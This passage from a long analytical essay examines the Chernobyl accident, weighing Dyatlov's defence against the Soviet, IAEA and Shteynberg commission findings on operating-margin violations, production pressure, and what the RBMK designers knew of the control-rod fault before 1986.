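The Soviet experts also wrote that the staff had completely disabled the reactor protection based on steam pressure and water level. Dyatlov called this "a fiction". The staff had lowered one pressure setting from 55 to 50 kg/cm², which the rules allowed, and the low-pressure signal stopped the turbine rather than the reactor. He did concede that the staff broke the rules on the water-level setting and on pump flow. He said two or three of the eight pumps were moving too much water, which could have torn them apart.

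### What did the staff know about the ORM?

The minimum operating reactivity margin is the clearest case of a rule that the staff broke and that affected the accident. The commission counted two violations. It assumed that the first, on the morning of 25 April, was deliberate, but Dyatlov disputed that violation because the computer's total left out some rods. The second lasted from about 01:00 on 26 April until the explosion.

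The 1986 account made the second violation look deliberate too. The USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy wrote that at 01:22:30 the operator saw a printout showing that the margin required an immediate shutdown, but the staff began the test anyway. If this were true, it would be the most damaging fact against them.

The Shteynberg commission found that no such calculation existed at the time. The figure came from later work at the Smolensk plant, so nobody in the control room had it.

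The figures that Tregub and Dyatlov remembered from around 01:00 were all above the limit of 15. Chernobyl Critical estimates that the growth of xenon from 00:39 onwards would have reduced the margin by no more than two rods. Someone who started from 18 and allowed only for xenon would therefore have expected to stay above the limit. But the extra pumps and the cold feedwater also forced the operators to withdraw rods.

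Dyatlov argued that the staff had also been misled about the power coefficient. Their measurements, made near full power, gave −1.7 × 10⁻⁴ β per MW, so they would have expected reducing power to restore some margin. The true coefficient at low power was positive, so reducing power decreased the margin instead.

He was right about the direction, but the expected gain was small. For the drop from 760 to 200 MW(th), it would have been 560 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.1β, which is 0.04% in reactivity with β at 0.0045. The 211 control rods together were worth at least 10.5%, or about 0.05% each, so an operator using the wrong coefficient would have expected less than one extra rod. The error was larger than this because the true effect went the other way.

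A fresh figure was also hard to get. The plant's computer system restarted three times in the last hour, and the last interruption in its records ran from 01:12:10 to 01:18:49. Even a five-minute calculation requested immediately afterwards would not have finished until 01:23:49, after the test had begun and someone had pressed AZ-5.

The staff could still have requested the margin between 01:00 and 01:12, or delayed the test until they had it. The IAEA thought that the operator probably did not know the margin during the test but probably did know that xenon was reducing it. That seems the most likely reading of the evidence. If it is right, the staff did not knowingly start the test with 6 to 8 rods, but they can still be faulted for starting without checking a margin that had recently been close to its limit.

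Dyatlov's position changed. In 1991 he wrote that the staff had mistakenly overlooked the fall below 15 rods, and that such a violation could lead to a major accident. Yet in the same article he maintained that they had committed no violations, and doubted that the ORM had been below 15 when the operator pressed AZ-5. By 1995 he accepted a figure of eight and wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the operators "have 7 rods on their conscience".

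Keeping to the limit would not have made the reactor safe. Chernobyl Critical cites G. Kopchinsky, who wrote a book with Shteynberg about the accident, for the view that the rods' dangerous effect could appear with an ORM as high as 18.

### Was it a shutdown or a reduction in power?

The 1986 list omits one possible violation that would have mattered more than most of those it includes. If the collapse of power at 00:28 counted as a short shutdown rather than a partial reduction, the rules barred the staff from raising the power again because they had too few control rods in reserve.

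A shutdown meant reducing power to zero, but the Operating Procedures did not specify whether this meant neutron power or thermal power. The Shteynberg commission concluded that the staff had broken the rule if it referred to neutron power, which one recorder had shown as zero, but not if it referred to thermal power. The commission declined to give a final verdict because both the rules and the instrument readings were contradictory.

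In Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov dismissed the distinction between neutron power and heat output because Unit 4 had no instruments that measured heat output directly. This weakens his own case, because if the operators could measure only neutron power, the rule presumably meant neutron power, which the recorder showed as zero.

His better argument came from the operator's log, where Toptunov wrote that he had lowered the automatic regulator's target, balanced the regulator and switched it on, as an operator would to handle a partial reduction in power. The recorder was also inaccurate at such low power. The staff had reasonable grounds for treating the event as a partial reduction, but under the stricter reading they should have ended the test at that point.

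### The decision to test at 200 MW(th)

The operating rules applied to the plant at all times, while the test programme set conditions for this one test. Running at 200 MW(th) and measuring vibration on turbine 8 during the night both departed from the programme but did not break an operating rule. A separate programme covered vibration at different loads, and the staff had carried out part of it on 25 April with the reactor at 1500 to 1600 MW(th).

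According to the IAEA, when the staff could not reach the prescribed power level, they "did not stop and think" and altered the test on the spot to suit the conditions they had. The agency called these unapproved changes the most reprehensible part of their conduct, because they knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended.

The Shteynberg commission replied that the staff could not be blamed for running the reactor below 700 MW(th), because no design, regulatory or operating document forbade it. It added that an automatic reduction from full power could bring a reactor into a similar state within about an hour, and that trying to shut it down might then repeat the accident.

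Dyatlov went further and denied that the figure of 700 had anything to do with safety. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that he had chosen it himself when he drew up the programme, because he expected the staff to check the main safety valves first. One valve could pass 725 tonnes of steam an hour, so the check needed considerable power. The rundown came last, and he set the same power for it so that the staff would not have to wait for the reactor's power to fall further.

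The numbers fit this explanation. At 200 MW(th) the reactor received about 240 tonnes of feedwater an hour, and in steady running it produces as much steam as it receives water. At the same ratio of steam to power, 725 tonnes an hour corresponds to about 600 MW(th), so 700 MW(th) would have been slightly more than enough to test one valve.

Dyatlov also rejected the IAEA's view that the staff could not have reached 700 MW(th). He argued that a reactor with a positive power coefficient gains power easily. He believed at the time that the coefficient was negative, so this can't have been his reasoning that night, but it bears on what was possible. Chernobyl Critical provides some evidence for his argument, reporting a signal at 00:49:19 that showed the automatic rods moving in to restrain the rise in power. The reactor could probably have gone somewhat above 200 MW(th), but with so few rods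 in reserve, it is doubtful whether it could have reached 700 and stayed there.

The commission was right that the staff broke no rule by choosing 200 MW(th), but the IAEA's criticism still holds. A programme sets conditions in advance so that people do not have to work them out during the test. Dyatlov knew why he had written 700, which makes his decision easier to understand. But he could not infer from that how the reactor would behave at 200 with most of its rods withdrawn, and nobody else reviewed the change. The lack of a rule also reflected how little the designers had studied operation at low power, so it was a poor reason for confidence.

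The commission thought that the choice of power had affected the scale of the accident, and that a test at 700 MW(th) might have avoided it, though nobody had studied this. Dyatlov replied that the reactor could also explode at 700, and that it was most dangerous at any power up to about 40% of full power, which includes the programme's whole range of 700 to 1000 MW(th). However, he gave no calculation for a test at 700, and an extra megawatt produces less additional steam by volume at that level than at 200. The prescribed power was probably safer than 200 MW(th), but still dangerous.

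### The trial and Dyatlov's defence

In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov, the chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, to ten years each in a labour camp. Boris Rogozhkin, the station shift supervisor, received five years, another man received three, and another received two. Dyatlov had been in prison since December 1986, and the authorities released him on health grounds in October 1990. None of the reactor's designers was among the defendants. The trial ended about two months before Soviet experts acknowledged the positive scram effect at a conference in Vienna.

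In his defence, Dyatlov argued in Nuclear Engineering International that operators will always make some mistakes, and that Soviet safety rules required the protection system to cope with them. In a reactor that complied with those rules, the worst result of that night's errors would have been an unplanned shutdown with no damage.

This is a strong argument, and the commission's findings support it. Operators who break a limit should still be able to rely on the emergency button to shut the reactor down. But Dyatlov also called the design the "sole reason" for the accident. The Shteynberg commission concluded that mistakes by the staff had started the accident and that the design had made its consequences disproportionate. The commission's conclusion fits the evidence better, because the staff had put the reactor into the state that made pressing the button so dangerous, even though they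 did not know what the button would do.

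## Did time and production pressure cause the departures from procedure?

The staff of Unit 4 could have abandoned the test more than once that night, and people often blame "pressure" for their failure to do so. This can mean that the staff were in a hurry, that the Soviet system rewarded output over caution, or that the demand for electricity had shaped the reactor and its rules years earlier. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

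### Did the staff hurry?

The clearest sign of haste is Razim Davletbaev's recollection that Dyatlov chased Akimov out of his chair for taking too long over the programme. The staff also kept lowering the power during the shift handover. They began the rundown without a current value for the ORM, which the computer would have needed another 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that at 200 MW(th) the job "should have been completed in 30 minutes". The rundown began about 23 minutes after the operators had steadied the power, so the work was on schedule. But expecting to finish soon can have an effect similar to hurrying. When half an hour of work remains, a shrinking margin seems tolerable, and waiting 15 minutes for a number would take half the remaining time.

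The accounts of the last few minutes describe a calm atmosphere. In a memoir translated by Chernobyl Critical, Davletbaev recalled that Akimov went to each operator before the rundown and asked whether they were ready. Even Grigory Lisyuk, who contradicted the other witnesses about the power surge, remembered a calm conversation about how it was time to shut the reactor down.

The staff had also spent 35 minutes with turbine 8 disconnected for the vibration measurement, which people in a hurry might have skipped. They did drop two other jobs that night, a live test of the main steam discharge valves and a trial of a new gas mixture for cooling the graphite. According to Chernobyl Critical, both needed more power than the reactor was producing after the collapse at 00:28. So the staff were prepared to drop a test when the reactor could not provide the right conditions. They still went ahead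 with the rundown, although its programme also called for more power.

The operators could have been short of time without anyone pushing them to produce more. After the power collapsed, xenon left them only minutes to choose between raising it and accepting a shutdown of a day or more. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) lists poor scheduling, inadequate procedures, unsuitable training and maintenance failures among the possible causes of undue time pressure. The night shift had barely read the programme and had to work out for themselves what to do after losing power.

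The popular story of a bullied crew owes much to *Chernobyl Notebook*, a memoir by the nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote a preface, which appears in an English translation filed with a letter from the Professional Reactor Operator Society (1990) to the US nuclear regulator. Sakharov called the memoir competent and truthful, and said it described the "disastrous overbearing pressure in the command system". Medvedev had worked at Chernobyl, knew many of the people involved and went there soon after the accident. But he was not in the control room, and by his own account he had once advised against hiring Dyatlov to head the reactor department. Sakharov could judge Medvedev's expertise and his picture of Soviet ministries, but could not confirm what Dyatlov said to Toptunov that night.

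The evidence of haste is stronger for other accidents. Reason mentions the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Its crew were overworked, and managers had pressed them hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. Neither the IAEA nor the Shteynberg commission reports any similar instruction or deadline for the night of 26 April.

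### What would stopping have cost?

Abandoning the test would not have reduced the electricity supply, because the grid controller had released the unit at about 23:00 and it was going to shut down anyway. Stopping after the power collapsed would have let maintenance begin about an hour earlier, so a manager who cared only about output should have welcomed it. Demand for electricity had kept the reactor at half power earlier, on 25 April.

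If the test had not gone ahead, the staff would have lost its result. Reason describes the shutdown as annual, so the next one might have been a year away. Auditors had already complained about the missing result, and Dontechenergo would have had to send its people again.

The turbine specialists from Kharkov were also waiting, with a unique mobile laboratory, and so was a group from the Kurchatov Institute that had flown in to test cooling the reactor with air on the morning after the shutdown. The May holidays were close too, and Chernobyl Critical says some of the shift, including Toptunov, were looking forward to time off.

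None of this was a strong reason to continue. The Kharkov specialists had finished their measurement by 01:16, and the air-cooling experiment was to follow the shutdown, so ending the rundown test early need not have affected that experiment. According to Chernobyl Critical, the 1985 rundown test took place after a planned shutdown rather than before one. If so, the staff could perhaps have tried again when the unit returned from maintenance, instead of waiting a year.

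Dyatlov, Fomin and Bryukhanov may have faced considerable personal consequences for reporting another failure, since the test had been outstanding for years, but neither the IAEA nor the commission tried to estimate them.

### Did anyone plan to run the test twice?

In 1986 the Soviet experts said the staff had blocked the two-turbine shutdown signal so they could repeat the test if it failed. If that were true, it would be the best evidence that the staff put getting a result ahead of protecting the reactor. A possible motive was that the oscilloscope had apparently recorded nothing in the 1985 test.

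However, they blocked the signal 40 minutes before the rundown, when they were about to disconnect turbine 8 for the vibration measurement. Chernobyl Critical also cites an RBMK engineer who thought the test could not have been repeated, because the electrical work would have taken perhaps an hour and xenon would have shut the reactor down by then.

The xenon part of this objection is weaker than it sounds. The equations used earlier for the wait at half power give a rough rate of growth at 01:23, with iodine at about 0.50 and xenon at about 1.04 of their steady levels at full power:

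0.075 × (4 × 0.50 − 1.19 × 1.04) ≈ 0.06 per hour

At five or six rods for each 0.1 of xenon, waiting an hour would have used up about three rods. The reactor had an ORM of 6 to 8 rods, so it could perhaps have kept running for that hour and had three to five left, although the graphite would have used up more as it cooled. The electrical work is a stronger reason to doubt that a repeat was practical.

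The timing of the AZ-5 button press also counts against a planned repeat. An operator pressed it 36 seconds after the steam valves closed, before anyone could have examined the recording. If the staff had been keeping the reactor available for a second attempt, they would surely have checked first whether the oscilloscope had worked this time. This argument assumes that they pressed the button as an ordinary end to the test, as most of the witnesses say. The recording was good and later showed that the slowing turbine had supplied enough voltage.

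Dyatlov's account rules out a repeat of the test, because he wrote that those at the briefing had agreed to press AZ-5 as the rundown began. He never learned why Akimov waited. Chernobyl Critical quotes a politburo meeting transcript, according to which Akimov wrote in hospital that, through a misunderstanding, he had been waiting for Kirshenbaum to confirm closing the valves or for an order from Dyatlov.

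This is believable because the written programme did not include shutting the reactor down. In the 1985 test the reactor had kept running for several minutes afterwards. The staff therefore agreed on the 1986 shutdown only by word of mouth, just before the test, and could easily have misunderstood who was to give the order.

### Did the system reward finishing?

The Shteynberg commission made the most direct official statement about production pressure. It wrote that output had always come first in the management of Soviet nuclear power, and that most plants still had a system of rewards and penalties based on this principle in 1991. When planned production conflicted with safety, the system encouraged operators to choose production.

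The commission added that habit "also played a role" on 26 April. When the staff ran into difficulties with the test, they broke some of the rules because they had long been used to reaching the set goal "at all costs".

This is an indirect explanation of the night, because the rewards were for electricity and the test produced none. The commission seems to mean that years of working for output had taught people to finish whatever they had started, including a test. That is plausible, but the commission gave no figures for bonuses or fines, cited no witness who mentioned them, and did not say which violations it had in mind.

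The pressure for output best explains the staff's decision on the morning of 25 April to keep going despite the low ORM reading at 07:10. Stopping then would have taken about half the unit's normal output off the grid many hours early. But that decision did not affect the accident, and the pressure for output is a weaker explanation for the later decisions that did.

Reason gives a general explanation for why production tends to take priority over safety. Effort put into production brings fairly certain results, and managers see them quickly. Information about safety is mostly negative, comes irregularly and is often misleading until there has been a serious accident. Kazachkov was describing this kind of feedback when he said that they had often had too few rods inserted "but nothing happened".

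A regulator can penalize departures from procedure when the plant does not. The IAEA regarded pressure to meet production goals as inevitable at any plant. It thought that only a dedicated operator and a strong, independent regulator with government backing could assure safety despite that pressure, and that the Soviet Union had no such arrangement. Until 1984, the committee supervising nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for designing the reactor. The commission did not consider the committee independent even after 1984, because it still belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity.

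The IAEA listed the regulator's inability to "counter pressures for production" among nine broader problems behind the accident. It did not link this to any particular decision on 26 April. The staff had not sent the test programme to the regulator, so even a stronger regulator could have intervened only if its rules had required the staff to submit it.

Some accounts also blame the plant's managers for putting Unit 4 into service in December 1983 without a rundown test. Soviet plans ran by the calendar year, so the managers may have been rushing to meet an annual target. The commission recorded the date and the missing test but gave no reason for the omission. Chernobyl Critical defends the managers on the grounds that the rundown existed only as a mention in the general operating regulations and another in a textbook. Making it work required extensive changes to the turbine and the electrical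 system.

This defence is only partly convincing, since the plant had run a test on Unit 3 the year before. That test failed, however, and the plant did not try the modified equipment until 1984. The managers may have been in a hurry at the end of 1983, but the missing test is poor evidence of it, because they had no equipment ready that was likely to pass.

### A reactor designed around output

The evidence that production pressure shaped the reactor itself is stronger, because it comes from design documents and government decisions. In 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan to add 11.9 GW of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 GW from RBMK reactors. The planners of the Chernobyl plant compared the RBMK with a gas-cooled reactor and the WWER, a pressurised-water reactor. The RBMK ranked last on engineering and economic grounds, but its development was further along and its equipment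 was easier to get.

According to the Shteynberg commission, the two ministries responsible chose the gas-cooled reactor in September 1968. Nine months later they switched to the RBMK because the equipment was more readily available. They were evidently trying to save time rather than money.

Cost did influence how the plants used their fuel. The longer a fuel assembly stays in the reactor, the more energy it yields for its cost. But with heavily used fuel and no extra absorbers, the reactor has a more positive void coefficient. The commission attributed the RBMK's high void coefficient to "a desire to attain large fuel burnups", meaning a large amount of energy from each assembly.

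Operators felt the effects of this long before 1986. When the void effect reached about +5β, an imbalance between the two sides of the core could develop within three minutes, and the reactor became hard to control. In 1976 the authorities decided to use fuel with 2% uranium-235 instead of 1.8%, and to add automatic regulators for separate regions of the core. But once the richer fuel had burned long enough, the void effect again approached +5β.

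After the accident, engineers put absorbers back into the RBMKs and raised the fuel's enrichment to 2.4% to compensate. The IAEA warned that plants would lose the benefit if they used the higher enrichment to keep fuel in the reactor longer.

It is less clear that the designers knowingly gave up safety for cheaper fuel. The commission wrote that the designers had foreseen a high positive void coefficient, whereas the design documents gave a negative one. Both may be partly right. The designers could have accepted the initial rise in reactivity they had calculated because they believed a complete loss of water would shut the reactor down. In that case, they misjudged the risk of long burnup rather than knowingly accepting it.

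They stated their priorities more openly in the design of the emergency system. They wrote that a plant supplying a large share of a grid's electricity could not use the traditional system, in which an emergency signal rapidly inserts rods to stop the reaction. Their system would instead make a controlled reduction in power to a level where the plant could keep running. They intended a complete shutdown only if the plant lost all its power.

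The commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid. The designers had some reason to consider the grid, because the sudden loss of a large plant can bring it down, and a nuclear plant needs outside power to cool its fuel. By 1986 several other signals could also trigger a full shutdown. But after the accident, engineers fitted all the RBMKs with a system that could insert more than 2β of negative reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, so the needs of the grid had not ruled out a fast shutdown.

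The protection against low water in the steam drums is the closest link between output and the events of that night. During an automatic partial reduction in power, the water level usually dipped to −600 mm, the shutdown setting for low power. If that setting had come on automatically, each such dip would have shut the reactor down completely. The designers therefore ruled out automatic switching and told the operators to turn a key when the alarms came on.

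Nobody turned the key on 26 April. If someone had, the reactor would probably have shut down automatically at about 00:34. The designers had preferred continued operation to an automatic shutdown, so they left turning the key to the operator, who was busy and forgot.

The commission took this as an example of a general practice. When designers had to choose between shutting the unit down and keeping it running, they chose to keep it running and gave the protective function to the operator, in whom they had "deep faith".

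Specialists from the Kurchatov Institute later gave another reason for relying on operators so heavily. Many years without accidents at Soviet military reactors had convinced people that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. That belief could explain why the 15-rod limit had no alarm or automatic shutdown, even if no one was concerned about output. It does not explain the water-level key, because the designers said the unwanted shutdowns were their reason for it.

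The commission also described a change in the emergency control rods between the draft and final designs. The 1965 draft had 68 of these rods, with absorbers 7 m long that covered the whole height of the core. The final design had 21, with absorbers 5 m long, and the version used for Unit 4 had 24. The commission did not give a reason for the change, so its account does not show that the motive was cost-cutting.

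### Ignorance, habit and deference

The staff's ignorance of the danger is enough to explain much of what they did, even without pressure. The Shteynberg commission thought that if the staff had known what a low ORM could do to the emergency system, they might have refused the job of protecting the reactor by hand. It also blamed senior designers for making the staff complacent by repeatedly insisting that the RBMK was extremely safe. Medvedev's memoir quotes a Soviet official who called reactors ordinary furnaces and their operators stokers.

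Figures from other plants make ignorance a reasonable first explanation to consider. Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984. It attributed 52% of the root causes to human performance. Of those, 43% were poor procedures or documentation, and 18% were lack of knowledge or training. Only 16% were failures to follow procedures, and 10% were planning or scheduling problems. These were mostly lesser events at plants of other designs, so the percentages are only a rough guide to Chernobyl.

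The operators knew about the 15-rod limit, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Ignorance of the danger explains why going below the limit did not frighten them, but not why they wanted to continue. They may have been more willing to continue because the plant had run the rundown test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 without damaging a reactor.

Deference to Dyatlov may also have played a part. On the day of the accident, Akimov wrote to Nikolai Karpan that all their actions had followed Dyatlov's instructions. Akimov had reason to say this because he was responsible for the shift, but Davletbaev's story about the chair makes it plausible that Akimov found Dyatlov hard to contradict. But Kazachkov's day shift had also accepted a very low ORM, and Dyatlov said that the operators were already raising the power when he returned to the room at 00:35.

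Members of a group can also persuade each other to be confident, or stay confident because nobody voices a doubt. Tregub had many questions about the programme and disliked the low power, but he left the decision to others. Group confidence is hard to distinguish from deference, since both make people keep quiet. Soviet psychologists had found the Chernobyl staff much like those at other plants, so if group confidence was the cause, it should have affected other RBMK crews too.

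James Reason wrote in 1990, before the two Soviet inquiries had reported, that the operators stripped the reactor of its remaining defences because they had to improvise in an unfamiliar and increasingly unstable situation. He overstated what they removed. The rules allowed the operators to block the two-turbine signal, and they left the water-level protection at the wrong setting rather than switching it off. But improvisation is a good description of how they settled on 200 MW(th).

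These explanations predict different things, though the surviving evidence tests them only in part:

| Explanation | What would support it over the others | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Operators break limits more often when a shutdown runs late | The ORM was already very low on the morning of 25 April, before the delay |
| Rewards for output | They break limits mainly when stopping would cost electricity | True of the morning of 25 April, but not of the night |
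| Ignorance | Operators who know the danger keep to the limit | No comparison is possible, because RBMK operators did not know it |
| Earlier successes | Departures grow after each one that does no harm | Kazachkov's remark fits, but it covers no particular dates |
| Deference to Dyatlov | Operators are more cautious when he is away | The day shift also accepted a low ORM |
| Group confidence | People have doubts but do not voice them | Tregub had doubts and left the decision to others |

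Ignorance and habit explain the low operating reactivity margin better than haste does, because the plant had also accepted low margins when nobody was behind schedule and no test was under way. Rewards for output may well have created that habit. The decision to test at 200 MW(th) is harder to explain this way, because it was a single choice by a few people. Dyatlov's authority and the wish to finish probably both influenced it.

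ORM printouts from other RBMK shutdowns would be the most useful further evidence. If operators elsewhere often went below 15 rods during shutdowns that were on schedule, haste would hardly be needed as an explanation. If they did so mainly when they were running late or the grid was short of electricity, the case for pressure would be much stronger.

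## Who knew of the danger before the accident?

The operators of Unit 4 did not know that pressing AZ-5 could raise the reactor's power, but engineers at two Moscow institutes had known for more than two years. The institutes were the Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology, which designed the RBMK, and the Kurchatov Institute, its scientific manager. The Shteynberg commission gives the fullest account of what the engineers knew. Its chairman, Nikolai Shteynberg, had reason to sympathise with the plant's staff, because he worked there until May 1983 and was its chief engineer after the accident (Kopchinsky and Shteynberg, 2011, *Chernobyl*). But his commission cites letters and reports by date and file number, and the most important letter survives.

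### Leningrad, 1975

Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant was the first RBMK-1000, and its builders also meant it as a trial for the rest. In 1972 the project's scientific head, Anatoly Aleksandrov, told the builders that the country needed the unit running quickly, to check the designers' physics and correct mistakes before building more (quoted in Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024, *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*).

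On the night of 30 November 1975, the shift was taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service and had lowered the reactor to half power. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, the one still carrying its full load, and the emergency system shut the reactor down. The crew restarted it and ran it with an ORM well below 15 rods, and a fuel channel broke and released radioactivity.

The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The commission found this unconvincing, because the specialists who met the following spring called for changes to the emergency system. The IAEA also concluded, in retrospect, that a local rise in reactivity could damage an RBMK. Yusov and colleagues, who rely mostly on memoirs, give a key role to the reactor operator, Mikhail Karrask. Viktor Abakumov, another engineer on that shift, later argued that strictly following the rules would have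 prevented any serious accident. An operator's poor decision and a dangerous reactor could both have contributed. But the other plants could learn nothing from an explanation that blamed one faulty channel.

According to the commission, nobody told the people running the other RBMKs the real causes of the Leningrad accident. Vitaly Borets, from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time but did not see the accident. If Dyatlov was right that the 15-rod limit was added to the rules because of that accident, Chernobyl's staff received the limit without an explanation of why it existed.

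The Soviet government approved the technical design of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 on 1 December 1975, the day after the Leningrad accident, which was too soon for anyone to have drawn lessons from it. The commission found that the designers never revised the reactor's technical design for any later unit either.

### Recommendations and calculations, 1976 to 1982

On 5 and 6 May 1976, the ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a group to refine its safety requirements. The resolution required the emergency system to act fast enough after a burst pipe to outweigh the reactivity added by steam. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The group asked both institutes to check the calculations and find out whether the existing system was adequate.

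Nobody built the faster system before 1986. The commission complained in 1991 that the recommendations had "still not been implemented", but at least one had been, since its own report mentions the fast system that engineers installed after the accident. Its rods move in gas, so they have no column of water to push out. The specialists of 1976 were worried about burst pipes, but their remedy would also have helped against the positive scram effect.

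In February 1977, the design institute proposed that the short rods below the core should enter it on an AZ-5 signal. The Shteynberg commission describes this as a way to offset the reactivity added by the other rods. If that was the purpose at the time, the designers knew of the effect more than six years before the tests that are supposed to have revealed it. Most plants did not make the change, and it was still pending at Unit 4 in April 1986.

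A study by the design institute in 1980 listed conditions that made an RBMK harder to control:

- A higher flow of water through a channel makes the reactor less stable.
- A lower ORM shifts every reactivity coefficient in the positive direction, except the one for fuel temperature.
- As the fuel burns, the total coefficient changes from negative to positive.
- At low power, the peak can exceed ten times the average, and rods near it can have tens of times the effect of distant ones.

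On the night of the test, Unit 4 had a high coolant flow, a low operating reactivity margin (ORM), well-used fuel and low power. The designers had described each of these conditions in a study six years earlier, but the study did not connect them to the fault in the control rods.

The institute used this study in its safety analysis for Chernobyl's next two units. Yet the safety report for those units set the absolute minimum ORM at 10 rods, below the 15 required at Unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute approved that report in February 1983, and the design institute approved it in April. Whoever signed it either did not connect the study with the limit or did not think the connection was important.

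In 1982, fuel failed at Chernobyl's own Unit 1. The IAEA names this accident and the one at Leningrad as signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK, and says the two led at most to very limited changes. It gives no details. The Abagyan group mentions two incidents, probably these, that almost completely destroyed a fuel channel. It attributes them to uneven power and interrupted water flow, and blames breaches of procedure.

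The group was reassured because the neighbouring channels had survived. Their survival is reasonable evidence about what happens when one channel fails alone, but poor evidence about a power surge, which can overheat many channels at once.

### The startup tests of 1983

Before a new reactor produces power, engineers start a weak chain reaction and calibrate the control rods by moving them and measuring how reactivity changes. Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania, the first of a larger model called the RBMK-1500, had its first self-sustaining reaction on 4 October 1983, according to World Nuclear Association's *Ignalina 1*. That November and December, engineers calibrating the rods at Ignalina and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 found that a rod lowered from its highest position initially added reactivity.

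The effect was small. In a letter written afterwards, the design institute gave a maximum of 0.01β for a single manual rod at Ignalina and 0.03β for 24 emergency rods moving together. It reported slightly smaller values from Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. Unit 3 was already running by 1982, so if its figures came from its own startup tests, someone had measured the effect before the official discovery.

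Neither figure looks alarming until one multiplies it by the number of rods. In Unit 4, 175 of the rods that AZ-5 moved had graphite displacers. Scaling up from the group of 24 gives:

0.03β × 175/24 ≈ 0.2β

Scaling up from the single rod gives:

0.01β × 175 = 1.75β

The first result is a manageable disturbance, while the second is well past prompt criticality. Neither is a prediction, because each rod's effect depends on where the power is concentrated, and the effects of several rods do not simply add up. But such a wide range was a good reason to do a proper calculation.

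The tests also took place in new cores, where boiling lowers reactivity and no xenon has built up yet. The engineers could find the fault in the rods, but they could not see how dangerous it would be in a core like Unit 4's in April 1986, where steam would amplify the first small rise in reactivity.

### The letters of December 1983 and February 1984

The Kurchatov Institute warned of the danger in writing on 23 December 1983. It described a reactor that drops to half power, for instance because a turbine has stopped. Xenon then reduces the ORM and distorts the power distribution until its peak is about 1.9 times the average over the height of the core. If the emergency system acts in that state, it may add reactivity. The institute thought more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

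This was close to what happened in 1986, though Unit 4 exploded at 6% of full power instead of 50%. Conditions were an even closer match on the morning of 25 April, when the reactor was near half power, xenon was building up and the ORM was around 15. If the operators had obeyed the rule and shut the reactor down then, they would have done so under the conditions the letter warned about, without knowing of the warning.

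The institute proposed that the designers change the rods so that no water remained below the displacers, and that the accident analyses be repeated using the rods' measured behaviour. It also proposed that, in the meantime, the operating rules limit how many rods could be fully out of the core. The Shteynberg commission thought these steps might have prevented the accident.

Ignalina Unit 1 began supplying the grid eight days after the letter, and Chernobyl's Unit 4 entered service the same month. *The Rapid Development of Nuclear Power*, Petrosyants's article in the IAEA's Bulletin, includes both in the 3500 MW of nuclear capacity that the country added in 1983. Together they made up 2500 MW of it. No document shows that anyone hurried them into service to meet the year's total, but neither inquiry mentions a proposal to delay them.

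The design institute followed with a letter on 2 February 1984, signed by its deputy head, Yuri Cherkashov. It went to officials in Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute and the directors of several RBMK plants, including Viktor Bryukhanov at Chernobyl. The letter proposed that operators of an RBMK-1000 should fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least 0.5 m inside the core. It also suggested lengthening the links between the absorbers and displacers, using rods without displacers, or even shortening the core by one metre.

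Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and explained why it had not caused trouble. During normal operation, up to a few dozen rods were partly inserted, and they began absorbing neutrons as soon as they moved. When all the rods went in together, these rods outweighed the rise in reactivity caused by the others, so nobody had ever observed an overall increase. According to the IAEA, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered "would never occur".

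This was a reasonable argument for a reactor with many partly inserted rods, but it relied on operators to keep them there without knowing why. The designers also had evidence that crews did not always keep enough rods in the core, because the Leningrad crew had gone well below 15 in 1975.

The claim that nobody had seen the effect in a full shutdown is also doubtful. V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote in 1987 that RBMKs had repeatedly given unusual signals of high or fast-rising power after the emergency system acted. He blamed the power ministry, which ran the plants, for not investigating. The passage the commission quotes gives no dates or readings, so it is hard to tell how many of these signals the rods caused.

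The commission was inconsistent about how much the designers understood. In one place it wrote that they had realised "the full extent of the danger" and failed to tell the operators, but in its conclusions it said they had not estimated the possible consequences. The second view fits Cherkashov's letter better, since he gave figures for single rods and small groups but none for a whole core in a bad state. This was partly because computer models that could follow the reactor in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident.

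### Would the 150-rod limit have worked?

The limit would have left almost all of the dangerous water in place. A fully withdrawn rod had 1.25 m of water below its displacer, and a rod lowered by 0.5 m still had 0.75 m. Suppose that 150 of Unit 4's 175 rods with displacers were fully out and the other 25 were 0.5 m in, as the proposal allowed. The columns of water would have had a combined length of:

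150 × 1.25 + 25 × 0.75 ≈ 206 m

With all 175 rods fully out, the total would have been 219 m, and the limit would have reduced the water that the graphite could push out by only 6%.

The Shteynberg commission reached the same conclusion by a different method. It calculated that a reactor could satisfy the proposed limit with an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods, fewer than the 6 to 8 that Unit 4 had just before the explosion.

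The existing 15-rod rule would still have applied, and the new rule about withdrawn rods would have prohibited the worst arrangement, with a few rods fully in and all the others fully out. It might have been more valuable as a warning, since operators who read the rule and the reason for it would have learned that the ORM affected the emergency shutdown. After the accident, engineers chose a stricter limit that required every rod to be inserted at least 1.2 m from above, which left only 5 cm of water below each displacer.

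### Why did the rules stay the same?

The remedies were not new or especially hard to think of, and engineers announced the main ones less than a month and a half after the accident.

| Proposal | Earliest known date | Position in April 1986 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
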